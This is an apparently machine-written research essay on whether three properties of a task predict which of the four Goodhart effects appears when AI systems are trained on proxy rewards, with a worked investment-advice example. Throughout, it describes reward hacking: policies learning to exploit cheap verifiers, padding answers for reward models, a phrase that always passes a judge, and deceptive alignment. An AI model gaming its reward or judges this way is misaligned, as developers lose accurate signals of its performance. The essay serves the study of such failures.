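# Do label noise, checking cost and resolution delay predict different Goodhart failures?

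## Three measures of how checkable a task is, and the forecast attached to each

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. In machine learning, developers rarely have a formula for what they want from an AI system, so they train it to raise a score they can compute. At first the score and performance on the real goal improve together, but often the score then keeps rising while performance on the goal does not. A common classification sorts these failures into four "Goodhart effects" (regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial) by what breaks the link between score and goal.

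A developer would like to know before training which Goodhart failures to expect. One guess is that they can be predicted from three properties of the task that people can measure in advance: how often the judges of its outputs are wrong, how much a proper judgment costs, and how long it takes to find out whether an output was good.

### Training on a stand-in for the goal

Suppose a company trains a language model to write investment advice. A client describes their savings, their age and how much risk they can stomach, and the model writes a short note on what to buy, hold or sell. The company wants notes that leave clients better off. A score for exactly that would be the gold reward, and nobody can compute it while the model is training. The company therefore trains on a proxy reward, an imperfect score that it can compute. (Experimenters who want to watch the two come apart need some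 gold reward to look at, so they appoint one. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a large trusted model play the part of the human judges.)

One kind of proxy is a reward model. Analysts read pairs of notes written for the same client and mark the better one, and a neural network learns from those marks to score any note. The network takes little compute to run, but it also learns whatever else correlates with the analysts' marks, such as length or a confident tone.

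Another kind is a verifier, meaning any checker that accepts or rejects an output. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from a verifier. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, groups verifiers into three families. Some compare a final answer with a reference answer, some run the output (a program against its tests, say), and some are language models acting as judge. The investment company could use all three by recomputing the bond yield that a note quotes, running the spreadsheet that comes with it, and asking a second model whether the note covers the client's tax position. Each can wrongly accept an output (a false positive) or wrongly reject one (a false negative), as when a checker that compares strings of text rejects "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2".

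Finance researchers have already built rewards of this sort. *Trading-R1* (2025) scores a model's calls, made on a five-step scale of trade signals, by how far the asset beat the market over a fixed period, minus trading costs, and penalizes calls in the wrong direction more heavily. *Alpha-R1* (2025) combines the return above a benchmark over a holding period, such as five days, with another language model's assessment of the reasoning. Both rewards use real market outcomes, but for the investment company they would still be proxies, because a five-day gain doesn't necessarily leave a client better off.

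There are two usual ways to optimize a proxy. The simpler is best-of-n, in which the model drafts n notes and the company keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The other is reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself (called the "policy"). In the common RLVR recipe, the policy writes a group of responses to one prompt, the verifier scores each 1 or 0, and training makes responses that score above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. If two notes out of eight pass, the average is 0.25, so each passing note is 0.75 above it and each failing note is 0.25 below. Training scales these gaps and uses them to adjust the policy.

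Both methods carry the outputs away from where they started. Researchers measure how far with the KL distance (short for Kullback–Leibler). To compute it, take an output y from the optimized policy, divide its probability under that policy by its probability under the starting one, take the logarithm, and average over many outputs:

KL = average of log [ π(y) / π₀(y) ]

For best-of-n, a shortcut formula for the distance from the start is log n − (n − 1)/n. The distance is 0.64 units for the best of 4 draft notes and about 5.9 for the best of 1,000, so it grows much more slowly than the number of drafts.

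Overoptimization occurs when further training on the proxy reward leaves the gold reward flat or falling. Say the analysts liked notes with a clear price target. Early in training, the notes get clearer targets, which clients can use. Later, every note states a precise gain that nobody could honestly promise, and the proxy reward is still rising.

### Label noise

Label noise is the share of judgments that differ from the correct one. If the analysts pick the worse note in 15 out of 100 pairs, label noise is 15%. Counting these errors requires an answer key, and a company that had one for investment advice would train on it. So in practice people estimate noise from disagreement, by giving the same outputs to two judges and counting how often their verdicts differ.

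The raw share of matches flatters the judges, because two people tossing coins match half the time. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of matching verdicts, and pₑ is the share expected if each judge kept the same approval rate but approved at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two analysts read 200 notes, each approves 100, and they reach the same verdict on 162. Observed agreement is 0.81, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is 0.31/0.5 = 0.62. If each analyst instead approves 180 notes and they still match on 162, chance agreement rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Kappa then falls to about −0.06, so the same 81% agreement is slightly worse than chance.

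The first of those cases is realistic. In *FinResearchBench II* (2026), financial analysts with about ten years' experience judged research reports against rubric items, and pairs of them agreed on 81% of verdicts, for an average kappa of 0.62. Agreement is far higher on more factual criteria. *MKA* (2026) tests AI systems on professional tasks, using rubrics that cover computed values and required fields. An automated grader matched human experts on 96.2% of its verdicts, against 57.6% expected by chance, for a kappa of 0.91. In *Evaluating Large Language Models (LLMs) in Financial NLP* (2025), five experts rated AI-written analyses of financial reports, and their agreement was near zero. The paper used Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but handles several judges and missing ratings. Alpha ranged from −0.07 to 0.11 for ratings of clarity.

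The correction also makes tasks with different numbers of options comparable. People and AI judges in *Fund2Persona* (2026) picked the same one of two pieces of personal financial advice 78.7% of the time, and the same best market commentary only 52.7% of the time. Guessing would give 50% on the advice and 20% on the commentaries. The corrected scores are 0.57 and 0.41, a much smaller gap than the one between the raw percentages.

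None of this is label noise yet. Getting from agreement to noise takes an assumption, normally that the judges err independently. If each errs at rate e on yes-or-no verdicts, they match when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

Agreement of 81% then puts e at about 11%. If the assumption fails, the estimate can be far off. Suppose both analysts overrate any fund that did well last year, and this habit gives them the same wrong verdict on 20% of notes. On the other 80%, each errs independently 5% of the time. Their verdicts match on 92.4% of notes, so the formula gives an error rate of 4%, when the true rate is 24%.

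Shared mistakes are a particular worry when the judges are AI models. *ICBCBench* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a test of financial research reports, compared human experts with AI judges after discarding the samples on which the experts agreed least. The experts still ranked pairs of reports the same way only 71% of the time, and their scores differed by an average of 15.4 points on a 100-point scale. The AI judges' scores differed by 5.8 points from each other and by 12.2 from the experts'. Li and colleagues call this super-human stability, but judges that all overrated polished prose would be just as stable. Gupta and Joshi cite a result that also suggests AI judges share mistakes, which is that nine leading ones carry about two effective votes.

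Disagreement can also overstate label noise. Two analysts with different attitudes to risk may give different verdicts that are each sound for their own clients, because no single label is correct for both.

### Checking cost and resolution delay

Checking cost is the time or money it takes to judge one output properly. Good figures are scarce. The best come from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on professional work from 44 occupations, which used software to log how long experts took to assess a deliverable. Each assessment took 109 minutes on average, worth $86 at the median wage for the occupation, while a professional took an average of 404 minutes, worth $361, to do the whole job from scratch. Gao and colleagues generated 100,000 comparisons to train and test their reward models. At the *GDPval* averages, that many expert reviews would take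 more than 180,000 hours and cost $8.6 million.

The company can have an AI judge read a note for a fraction of a cent, but that doesn't make investment advice cheap to check properly, because the AI judge isn't the proper check. Patwardhan and colleagues trained an automated grader for their own test. It matched the experts' preferences 66% of the time, while experts matched each other 71% of the time, and they still do not treat it as a full substitute. Developers can sometimes lower the true cost by paying in advance. Once somebody has written good test cases for a programming problem, checking each further solution costs almost nothing. Estimates of checking cost should therefore list the cost per check and the cost of building the checker separately.

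Resolution delay is the time, naturally measured in days, between an output and the outcome that shows whether it was good. In *FutureWorld* (2026), the system prompts a model for the probability of a future event, stores the answer with a scheduled resolution date, and fills in the reward when that date arrives and the result is public. *Future-as-Label* (2026) describes the same general idea as an extension of RLVR to questions that only time can settle.

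For the investment company, the delay depends on which outcome it picks. It can measure a five-day return after five days, but it takes half a century to learn whether a 35-year-old's pension lasted. Choosing a nearer outcome always shortens the delay but substitutes another proxy, so the figure to record is the delay for the outcome the client cares about.

Cost and delay can occur separately. Looking up a share price a year from now costs nothing but means waiting a year, while an expert's review of today's note costs $86 and is ready this afternoon. The two are easy to confuse because both make a task "hard to verify". *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to that phrase altogether and likens it to dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens.

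### What an existing law of verifiability forecasts

The best-known attempt to predict something from how checkable a task is comes from the AI researcher Jason Wei, whose essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025) proposes that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei lists five properties that make a task verifiable:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
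- checking a solution takes a few seconds;
- many solutions can go through the check at once;
- the check has low noise, which Wei defines as tracking solution quality as tightly as possible;
- the reward is continuous, so that solutions can be ranked and not only passed or failed.

Wei's properties only partly overlap with the three measures. Checking cost covers the third property and some of the second. Resolution delay covers the rest of the second, and Wei's own example is a novel diet ("Eat only bison and broccoli"), which takes a moment to propose and years to test. Wei's low-noise property covers more than label noise as defined above, because a checker with one consistent blind spot would also track quality badly. The first property bears on whether label noise is well defined, and the fifth matches none of the three measures.

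The larger difference is that the law predicts whether training will succeed. According to the law, AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. For a task that doesn't meet these conditions, the law implies only that training will be harder. It therefore classes investment advice as difficult whether analysts disagree about the advice or its results take fifty years to arrive.

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) proposes a different set of three dimensions for the reward signals used to train coding agents: whether the signal can be produced at scale, how much of the user's intent it reflects, and whether it holds up against a model optimizing against it. The paper argues that most methods achieve two of the three. Expert review, for instance, reflects the user's intent and holds up under optimization, but does not scale. The paper cites the classification of Goodhart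 effects but does not link particular dimensions to particular effects.

### The three claims

The hypothesis tries to say how training will fail, and it is really three separate claims.

1. High label noise forecasts the regressional effect, in which selecting on a proxy also selects its errors, so that the true gain is smaller than the proxy suggests. The intuition is the one behind any contest with erratic judges. The top-scoring note out of a thousand is probably good, and it probably also got lucky.
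2. High checking cost forecasts the adversarial effect, in which an agent with a different goal makes the proxy fail. If a proper check costs $86, the company will train against a cheap one. A policy that gets reward for passing the cheap check, over many thousands of attempts, has every chance to stumble on what the check lets through, and nobody is reading closely enough to notice.
3. Long resolution delay forecasts the extremal effect, in which optimization reaches a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. The company can only learn what good advice looks like from advice whose results are in. When results take years, the policy may long since have moved on to kinds of advice that nobody has ever seen play out.

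The causal effect, where proxy and goal were correlated without the one causing the other, has no measure attached to it.

The mapping is useful only if each measure predicts its paired failure better than it predicts the other two, as label noise would have to do for the regressional effect. A finding that noisy, expensive or slow checking is bad for training in general would be unsurprising.

Gao and colleagues have already published parts of this. They link the regressional effect to noise in the proxy, and the extremal effect to distribution shift, in which optimized outputs drift away from the examples the reward model learned from. The first link covers most of claim 1, but their noise is in the proxy's score, whereas label noise is in the proxy's training data, and a network that averages over many labels may not pass it on. The second link covers half of claim 3. The other half, that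 a long delay produces the shift, is an inference. They offer no evidence on the adversarial effect because they thought their models were too weak to show it.

Claim 2 has the least support. Its first step is that verification on complex tasks involves a trade-off between cost and accuracy, which Egashira and colleagues (2026) state in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. MIT Sloan reports a similar concern from researchers who call using AI to check AI a "tempting shortcut". The second step is that a policy will exploit a low-cost verifier, and *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this some support. In that study, a policy exploited a verifier that had 76–82% agreement with a reference panel more than it exploited one with 92%. But agreement with a panel measures noise, which this scheme uses to forecast only the regressional effect. If it also forecasts exploitation,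 that is a problem for the scheme.

A literature search in early December 2026 found no work that states or tests the three claims together. In the closest experiment, reported in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast the type of failure before training. Their predictors were how often a verifier ranks a worse answer above a better one, whether it tends to score too high or too low, and how often its reward reaches the maximum in a short pilot run. They did not include checking cost or resolution delay.

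## The four Goodhart effects and how to tell them apart

Each of the three claims predicts a particular Goodhart effect, so testing them requires a way to tell which effect has occurred. The names come from Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who argued in a blog post that proxies fail in at least four ways. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defined the four more exactly and divided some of them further.

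### The definitions

Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a "regulator" who wants states of the world that score high on some goal but can see only a proxy for it. The regulator permits only states whose proxy value is above a set threshold, much as best-of-n keeps only the top draft. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimization makes the statistical relationship between proxy and goal collapse. MIRI's announcement post, *New paper*, illustrates all four kinds with basketball.

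The regressional effect needs nothing but noise. Suppose that

proxy = goal + noise

and that the noise has nothing to do with the goal. Options with very high proxy values then tend to have lucky noise, and to be worse than those values suggest. Height helps at basketball, yet a random seven-footer is probably not as good as the best player, who is 6'3" in MIRI's example. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental effect, because every inexact proxy produces it.

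The extremal effect occurs when very high proxy values go with conditions unlike those in which anyone observed the relationship. The tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, reached 8'11" because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two versions. In "model insufficiency", the true relationship is the same everywhere, but the regulator learned a simplified form of it from a limited range. A straight line can fit a short stretch of a curve well and miss badly further along. In a "change in regime", the relationship itself is different beyond some point *a*:

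goal = proxy + x, when the proxy is at most *a*
goal = proxy + y, when the proxy is above *a*

Their example is wind speed, which depends on altitude differently below and above the atmospheric boundary layer. More low-altitude data would help with the first version but not the second.

The causal effect occurs only when the regulator acts on the world rather than just choosing among its states. The proxy and goal are correlated, but the action raises the proxy through a causal path that doesn't pass through the goal. For example, someone who wants to be taller might take up basketball after noticing that good players are tall, but playing won't make them taller. The regulator can intervene on a shared cause of the proxy and goal, on a step between them, or on the proxy itself. A teacher who changes the grades in the register intervenes on the proxy without increasing what students have learned.

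The adversarial effect involves a second agent with a different goal. In Garrabrant's version, this agent knows which proxy the regulator uses and makes high proxy values coincide with what the agent wants, as when aspiring professionals lie about their height. Manheim and Garrabrant separate two cases. In "adversarial misalignment", the agent already has its own goal and acts knowing that the regulator will select on the proxy. In a "Cobra effect", the regulator creates the problem by paying for the proxy. The British in colonial India supposedly did this when they offered a bounty on dead cobras and people began to breed them.

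In both cases the agent does its damage through the other three effects, by pushing the system into an extreme region, making the noise worse or tampering with a cause. One failure can therefore correctly carry two labels, the adversarial label for who broke the link between proxy and goal and another for how it broke.

### Selecting and intervening

The causal effect has the clearest test. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that a mistaken belief about causes can worsen regressional or extremal effects when the regulator only selects, but produces a causal effect only when the regulator intervenes. Suppose well-researched notes tend to be long because the facts take up space, but length itself does nothing for clients. The company will get well-researched notes on average if it picks the longest ones from an existing pile, but if it orders its writers to produce longer notes, they will add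 padding.

Best-of-n only selects among outputs from the starting model, whereas reinforcement learning changes the model, which can learn to pad its answers. An idealized version of reinforcement learning with a penalty on KL distance would also be pure selection, because it only multiplies each output's starting probability by a factor that depends on its reward. In real training, however, adjusting the network for one output also changes the probabilities of others. Gao and colleagues describe the causal effect as selection for length producing longer answers that are no better, even though length and quality share a cause. On Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions, that could happen under reinforcement learning but shouldn't happen under best-of-n.

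The regressional and extremal effects are harder to tell apart, since both can occur under selection. If the noise is well behaved and only the regressional effect is present, the gold reward still rises with the proxy, but more slowly. A falling gold reward points to badly behaved noise or to another effect. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of AI agents, compares the difference between the regressional and extremal effects to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. It warns that an extremal failure may show no sign under weak optimization.

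The same overview proposes that, roughly speaking, the regressional effect appears first as optimization gets stronger, followed by the causal, the extremal and finally the adversarial. If this is right, the amount of optimization is a rival explanation to the three claims. A company that trains lightly would see mostly regressional effects and one that trains hard would see extremal ones, however noisy the labels or slow the outcomes. Anyone testing the claims would have to compare tasks at similar amounts of optimization.

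### Is an overlong answer extremal or causal?

Reward models tend to favor longer answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence of this bias from the first uses of human feedback on language models to the present. Researchers don't agree on which Goodhart effect it is.

Gao and colleagues use answer length to illustrate both the extremal and causal effects. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a review of 373 studies, classify growing verbosity as causal. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) in effect does the same, with a diagram in which surface features such as length raise the predicted reward but have no path to the true preference. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, use both kinds of explanation. They describe verbosity as a trait with no causal connection to success, and also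 say that strong optimization pushes a policy toward outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data.

The answer depends on what extra length does at ordinary lengths, which the company could test. Suppose the reward model was trained on notes of 200 to 1,000 words. An editor could stretch some 400-word notes to 600 words in the way the trained policy does, perhaps by restating points and adding caveats, and experts could compare the two versions. If the longer versions are no better, this kind of length never caused quality, and the reward model's higher scores for it are a causal error even in the middle of the range. If notes stretched this way are better at 600 words but worse at 3,000, the failure is extremal.

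The same reward model could produce both results, each on different prompts. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that annotators favor the longer response on some prompts. On those prompts, two methods of weakening the link between a reward model's scores and response length more than doubled the model's failure rate.

Whether a causal Goodhart effect has occurred also depends on the choice of gold reward. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) suggests that annotators may unconsciously take longer answers to be more thorough. Padding an answer would then raise their approval, so there is no causal Goodhart effect if the gold reward is that approval, but there is one if the gold reward is how well clients do.

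Resolution delay matters much less for a causal failure than for an extremal one. Even if every result arrived the same day, the long notes in the original pile would still have done better on average because they were well researched, and a reward model trained on those results would still learn to score longer notes higher. The company would discover the error only by trying padded notes and recording how they did.

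### Is a phrase that always passes adversarial?

Suppose an AI judge accepts any note containing one reassuring phrase. The policy happens to write the phrase in one note out of fifty. That note passes, so training makes the phrase a little more likely. After enough rounds, the phrase appears in every note. This can happen even if the policy has no information that a judge exists.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how little the process requires with a toy example. A model gives one of three answers, with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2% and true acceptability of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 60% acceptability and 40% a spurious score. Optimization multiplies each answer's probability by exp(reward/λ), where a smaller λ means stronger optimization.

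If the third answer has a spurious score of 1 and the others have 0, the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64.

| Optimization | Share of the third answer | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0.74 |
| Mild (λ = 0.1) | 9% | 0.82 |
| Strong (λ = 0.02) | 86% | 0.47 |

Mild optimization helps because it mostly moves probability from the second answer to the first, but strong optimization concentrates it on the rare bad answer. The model contains no agent with goals or knowledge, so the natural label is extremal Goodhart, in which a pattern that held for common outputs fails for a rare one with a very high score.

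*Embedded Agency* defines the adversarial effect more narrowly, as agents "intelligently manipulating" the proxy. Garrabrant's definition similarly requires an agent that has a different goal and knows about the proxy, and Gao and colleagues require a policy that actively manipulates it. On this strict reading, the reassuring phrase isn't adversarial. *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart’s Law* makes similar distinctions. It treats a boat-racing agent that circles forever to hit the same reward blocks as extremal, an agent that rewrites its own reward function as causal, and only deceptive alignment (roughly, a system that behaves well in training because it is pursuing some other goal) as adversarial.

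On a looser reading, any learned exploitation counts as adversarial. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) describes the textbook case of reward hacking as an agent learning to exploit a reward given for the wrong behavior, and Ulurmak and Kurban list reward hacking as a candidate for the adversarial effect. Together, these descriptions would make "reward hacking" a term for the adversarial effect. The Cobra effect in the original classification gives this reading some support, since reinforcement learning directly rewards a policy for the proxy. But the cobra breeders wanted money before anyone offered a bounty and knew what the bounty was for, which weakens the comparison.

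Both readings can also apply to the same case. *Embedded Agency* argues that a large enough search space is bound to contain some elements that implement adversarial strategies, so a blind training process could produce an adversarial policy. Wang and colleagues allow for this by distinguishing policies that only amplify superficial features from those that treat the judge as an object to manipulate.

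Seeing the phrase is not enough to tell these apart. Ulurmak and Kurban say that an adversarial interpretation is weaker if the suspicious difference in behavior disappears once researchers control for how well the model understood the prompt, for ordinary distribution shift and for errors by the evaluator. The company could try telling the policy that a different judge, who dislikes the phrase, will read the next note. The policy would probably keep writing the phrase if it was only a habit, but would stop if it was trying to please the judge. Stopping would show only that the policy takes account of its judge, which it could do without having any goal beyond a high score.

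### How the claim about cost changes

On the loose reading, the claim about checking cost predicts more learned exploitation on tasks with high checking costs. Researchers can test this by training policies on several tasks and counting how often each policy learns to earn reward for outputs that a proper check would reject. But on this reading the reassuring phrase is both adversarial and extremal, so finding more of these phrases on tasks with high checking costs wouldn't show that checking cost predicts the adversarial effect any better than it predicts the extremal one.

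The strict reading reduces the double counting but leaves a gap in the argument. Checking cost might predict how much harm an adversarial policy does, because expensive checks could let a policy with a goal of its own do more harm undetected. But there is no obvious reason for checking cost to predict whether a policy has such a goal. That presumably depends on how capable the policy is and how the company trained it, and two policies could differ in this on the same task at the same checking cost.

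An experiment in which a policy learns to fool a verifier therefore supports only the loose claim, because the strict claim also requires evidence of a separate goal.

### Objections to the classification

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a forum post, raises three objections. The first is that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful. The post's author later accepted the category but still wanted to subdivide it, for instance into agents that corrupt the information their overseer receives and agents that follow a badly shaped incentive. An example of the second kind is a simulated robot that learned to end its episode early by walking out of bounds, because staying in the room mostly earned it penalties.

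Manheim replied that the 2018 paper had described this category as needing more work, and pointed to a follow-up. That follow-up, *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018), divides failures among several agents into five types. They include accidental steering, where agents jointly push a system somewhere at least one of them didn't anticipate, and input spoofing, where one agent feeds another false evidence. This division helps when there are clearly several agents, but it doesn't settle whether a policy in training counts as an agent. Manheim also allows that agents may "stumble into or intentionally exploit" a weakness.

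The second objection is that the categories don't belong to one scheme, because the regressional and extremal effects are defined statistically and the adversarial effect is defined in terms of agents. That makes it hard to show that the four never overlap or that they cover every case. The post's author came to regard this mixed scheme as the best anyone can realistically do. Manheim answers that all multi-agent failures are really single-agent failures caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination, which accepts the overlap and explains it. *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law* also expresses uncertainty about where the adversarial effect fits, since an adversary can use any gap between proxy and goal.

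Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* avoids the problem by describing every failure as a mistake about a causal diagram. The mistake can be about which variables affect which (causal Goodhart), the mathematical form of an effect (extremal Goodhart), or the distribution of the random parts. The typology treats the adversarial effect as a change in the environment since the regulator learned the diagram. This is tidier, but it leaves out that somebody changed the environment on purpose, which is what a developer worried about deception would most want to know.

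The third objection is that Goodhart's law was hardly meant to describe the regressional effect. If taller players are still better on average across the whole range of heights, then height is as good a measure as it was before anyone selected on it, though an imperfect one. The post suggests reserving Goodhart's name for failures beyond the unavoidable shortfall that comes from selecting on an imperfect measure.

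The post mentions a partial statistical reply but sets it aside. Suppose quality and noise are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. The correlation between proxy and goal is then 0.71 across all notes, but only about 0.30 among the 1% with the highest proxy values. In that sense the relationship does weaken at the top, although a higher proxy value still means a better note on average. Manheim and Garrabrant's own defense is that the effect is unavoidable. If every imperfect proxy produces a regressional effect, predicting that one will occur is trivial, so label noise is useful to the hypothesis only if it predicts how large the effect will be.

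People also use the names of the four effects inconsistently. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) uses "regressional" for a correlation that breaks down at the optimum, which sounds more like the extremal effect. Ulurmak and Kurban advise treating the four categories as "candidate analogues, not diagnoses" until there is evidence of the mechanism.

### The effect without a predictor

The three claims leave out the causal effect, and a small experiment suggests that no measure of the task alone could predict it. Ashton (2020), in *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a dog that wants to walk in the sun. Air pressure determines the coming weather. The dog can't see the pressure, but it can see a barometer that is right 90% of the time, and press a button that makes the barometer read "high". The best strategy is to wait for a genuine high reading and then go out without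 a coat.

Ashton trained two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, A2C and DQN, on this problem ten times each. A2C found the best strategy in all ten runs. DQN learned every time to press the button when the reading was low, and averaged a reward of 2.05 against A2C's 4.15. When Ashton let the dog see the pressure directly, DQN stopped making the mistake. Ashton guesses that DQN learns from a store of past experiences in which genuine high readings and button presses look the same.

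The reward in this world is exact, takes no effort to check and arrives as soon as the dog goes for its walk. The three measures are therefore at or near zero for both algorithms, yet one algorithm showed the causal effect in every run and the other in none. This is a toy problem, and its proxy is a reading the dog observes, whereas a reward model supplies the reward itself. Still, it shows that causal failures can occur when all three measures are low.

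Leaving the effect out also distorts tests of the other claims. A researcher with only three labels would most likely classify padded notes as extremal. If those notes came from a task with slow outcomes, they would count as support for the claim about resolution delay, even though faster results wouldn't have prevented the padding.

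## What overoptimization curves can show about the cause of a failure

A single padded or odd output rarely reveals which Goodhart effect produced it, so researchers often plot the gold reward against the amount of optimization. If label noise, checking cost and resolution delay each changed the shape of this curve differently, it would be fairly easy to test whether they predict different failures. Gao and colleagues introduced the method and also proposed a way to identify Goodhart effects from the curves.

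### The original experiment

Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as their gold model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They held back 10% of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

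The gold score typically rose and then fell. Two formulas fit the curves well. Both use d, the square root of the KL distance, and set the gold reward to zero at the start:

best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)
reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

Roughly, α is how fast the gold reward climbs and β is how strongly the curve bends back down. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at α²/(4β) when d = α/(2β). If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the peak is 1.25 at d = 2.5, which corresponds to the best of about 1,400 drafts. Doubling β halves the height of the peak and moves it to the best of about 12 drafts.

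Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Its two coefficients changed smoothly with proxy size. In reinforcement learning, a single value of α worked for every proxy size, and only β changed.

These smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and the curves for individual prompts are much less smooth. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer that a small proxy scored highest out of 10 was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. The proxy's top answer out of 100 was about a tornado and had a gold score of −0.34. Its top answer out of 30,000 was about a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the score for "A sponge".

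### How the two coefficients came to stand for Goodhart effects

For the regressional effect, Gao and colleagues use the simple model of a goal plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. Among outputs with a given proxy score, the average gold reward is then above its overall mean by a fixed fraction of the proxy's excess:

fraction = variance of gold / (variance of gold + variance of noise)

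If the two variances are equal, an output that scores 4 points above average on the proxy has an expected gold reward 2 points above average. This ratio is the same at every score, so the expected gold reward keeps rising with the proxy.

In the experiments, proxy scores grew roughly in proportion to d. Under this simple model, the gold reward would also grow in proportion to d, but with a lower slope. Gao and colleagues therefore interpret the gap between the proxy's slope and α as the size of the regressional effect.

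In "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization", Gao et al. attribute the fall in gold reward, and so most of β, to the extremal effect. Larger proxies had a smaller β, which is consistent with their being more robust. Gao et al. expect the causal effect to look much like the regressional one on these curves. They don't expect models as weak as theirs to show the adversarial effect, but they warn that stronger models might break the trends.

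This reading has several problems, although it would fit the hypothesis. Noisy labels would show up in α, slow outcomes in β, and costly checks as a departure from both formulas.

### Why the coefficients are weak evidence about causes

The biggest problem for the claim about label noise is that the experiment had no label noise. The gold model defined the correct answer and labeled every pair accordingly, so neither α nor β can reflect mistakes by annotators. (Gao and colleagues did try drawing labels at random according to the gold model's confidence, but found the results noisier.) Any noise in the proxies' scores must have come from somewhere else, such as too little data or too small a network. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies barely beat chance even though every label was correct. The experiment shows that a proxy can be noisy without label noise, but not how much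 noise incorrect labels would add. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), a later study of how gold reward depends on the amount of preference data, does include noisy labels.

The regressional reading also depends on the slope of the proxy's score, which Gao and colleagues couldn't model to their satisfaction. A straight line fit the best-of-n proxy scores poorly, and their fits underestimated the proxy scores at larger distances. This matters most in reinforcement learning, where α was the same for every proxy size, so any difference in regressional effect between a small proxy and a large one has to come from that slope.

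That slope also depends on the scale of the proxy's scores. After the experiments, Gao and colleagues rescaled each proxy so that its confidence better matched the gold model's on held-out comparisons. In their simple model, a perfectly calibrated proxy would have no gap, because a note that it scores at 2 is worth 2 on average, but it would still choose worse notes than the gold model would. Comparing best-of-n on the proxy with best-of-n on the gold model would measure the loss better, and anyone with a gold model can run that comparison.

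In the reinforcement learning formula, α is the gold reward at d = 1, not the curve's initial slope, which is infinite, as Gao and colleagues point out. Where d = 1 falls depends on the unit of KL distance. Switching from natural units to bits multiplies every d by 1.2. The gold scores stay the same, but the new α equals (α + 0.18β)/1.2. Part of what counted as extremal now counts toward the regressional term, which shouldn't happen if the formula really separated the two causes.

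### What each claim predicts

The three claims still make predictions about curves, whatever α and β mean.

Suppose noisy labels add well-behaved noise to the proxy's scores, as Gao and colleagues assume. If the investment company could pick the best of 1,000 notes by true quality, it would gain 3.24 standard deviations of quality. If the proxy adds noise with the same variance as quality, the gain falls to 2.29, and with three times that variance it falls to 1.62. A given amount of noise reduces the gain by the same proportion however many notes the company chooses from, so it lowers the whole curve without creating a peak.

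If the resolution delay is years long, the company has to train its reward model on notes from an old policy. The new policy's notes may be quite different, so the reward model's errors should grow faster as training goes on. This would mean a larger β, with an earlier peak or a steeper fall.

But the delay can't change the curve from a single round of training on a fixed set of results. A thousand notes with known outcomes produce the same reward model whether those outcomes took a week or a decade. The delay does limit how often the company can collect new results, and in Gao and colleagues' formula for repeated retraining, extra rounds help only through the β term. The delay may also leave the company with fewer results in total, which would make the proxy worse in general. A fair test of the claim therefore has to give fast and slow tasks the same number of results and compare them over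 several rounds of retraining.

A verifier with a low checking cost may have an exploitable flaw that the policy hasn't found yet. The gold reward follows its usual curve until the policy finds the flaw, at which point the proxy reward jumps and the gold reward drops. The claim therefore predicts a sudden break. Gao and colleagues similarly suggest that adversarial effects may come with abrupt changes that their formulas don't capture.

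Averaging can easily hide such a break. If one draft in 1,000 contains a phrase that always gets the top score, the best of 10 drafts contains the phrase about 1% of the time, the best of 100 about 10%, and the best of 1,000 about 63%. If the phrase is more common on some prompts than others, the breaks come at different values of n, and the averaged curve bends gently, just as it would with a larger β. Researchers would have to look at prompts and training runs one by one, and read the outputs, to find the exploit.

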